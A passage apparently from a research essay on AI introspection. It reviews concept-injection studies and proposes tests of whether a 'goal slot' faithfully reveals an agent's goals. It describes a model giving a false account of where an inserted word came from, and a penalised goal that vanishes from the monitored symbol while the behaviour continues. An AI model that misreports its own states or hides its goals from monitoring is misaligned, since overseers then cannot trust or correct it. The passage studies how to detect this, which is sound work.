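A bigger problem for Kautz is that a model that detects a concept may not be able to name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment extensively on open models and analysed their wrong guesses. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, that study concluded that models can tell that something is abnormal but cannot reliably tell what, and often guess common words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how well a model could distinguish nine injected concepts and found at most 1.66 of the 3.17 bits of information needed to identify them perfectly.

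*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate parts of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that make the model answer "no" by default. Naming relies mostly on later layers. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share it both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to only 24.1%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

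*Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions what detection consists of, since the model may represent the fact that it is having a certain thought, or may just react to an irregularity and report it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that the model represents its own state. The distinction matters more for Graziano's schema, which has to be a model of attention, than for Kautz's, which only needs the right symbol to appear. Still, the solver would need more than a signal that something is unusual, because that signal would not specify whether the mouse wants cheese or a hazelnut.

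Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned intentions, which are closer to goals. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into Claude's activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its internal state, as a good report should, but the injected state led it to give a false account of where the word came from. A goal slot could similarly show a goal accurately without showing that somebody else had put it there.

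### Tests for a goal slot

An earlier test, deleting Go_To(Cheese) while the mouse still attends to the cheese, would show whether the symbol starts the search. It would not show whether the symbol determines what the mouse does next, or whether the mouse has other goals. Four further tests would check this:

| Change | Result if the slot is faithful | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
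| Inject the vector for a different goal into the network | The new goal appears in the slot, and the mouse pursues it | The mouse pursues a goal that the slot doesn't show |
| Replace Go_To(Cheese) with Go_To(Hazelnut) in the slot | The mouse goes to the hazelnut | The mouse still goes to the cheese |
| Keep the goal but add a cue that the decoder ignores | The mouse still pursues the goal | The mouse pursues something else |
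| Penalise a forbidden goal, then watch the mouse where no penalty applies | The mouse stops pursuing it | The symbol disappears but the behaviour continues |

The engineer should compare each change with a random change of similar size, as in Sokoban. She should also write the new goal into the slot at every step, because the network might otherwise restore the old one. In the last test, she has to judge the mouse by where it goes, because the penalty may have corrupted its schema.

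A single success in each test would not be enough. If the mouse followed the replaced goal 80% of the time and a random symbol sent it to the hazelnut 30% of the time, the slot would influence the mouse but would not reliably show what it was pursuing. To find out what the mouse was pursuing in the remaining 20%, the engineer could probe its hidden states for a goal that the decoder had missed.

The engineer should also count how often the mouse acts while the slot is empty. If the mouse follows habits 95% of the time, a slot that passed every test would explain only the other 5%. A habit can still serve a purpose, such as keeping away from the cat, but the engineer would have to find that purpose by examining the network's activations or by moving the cat to see how the mouse responds.
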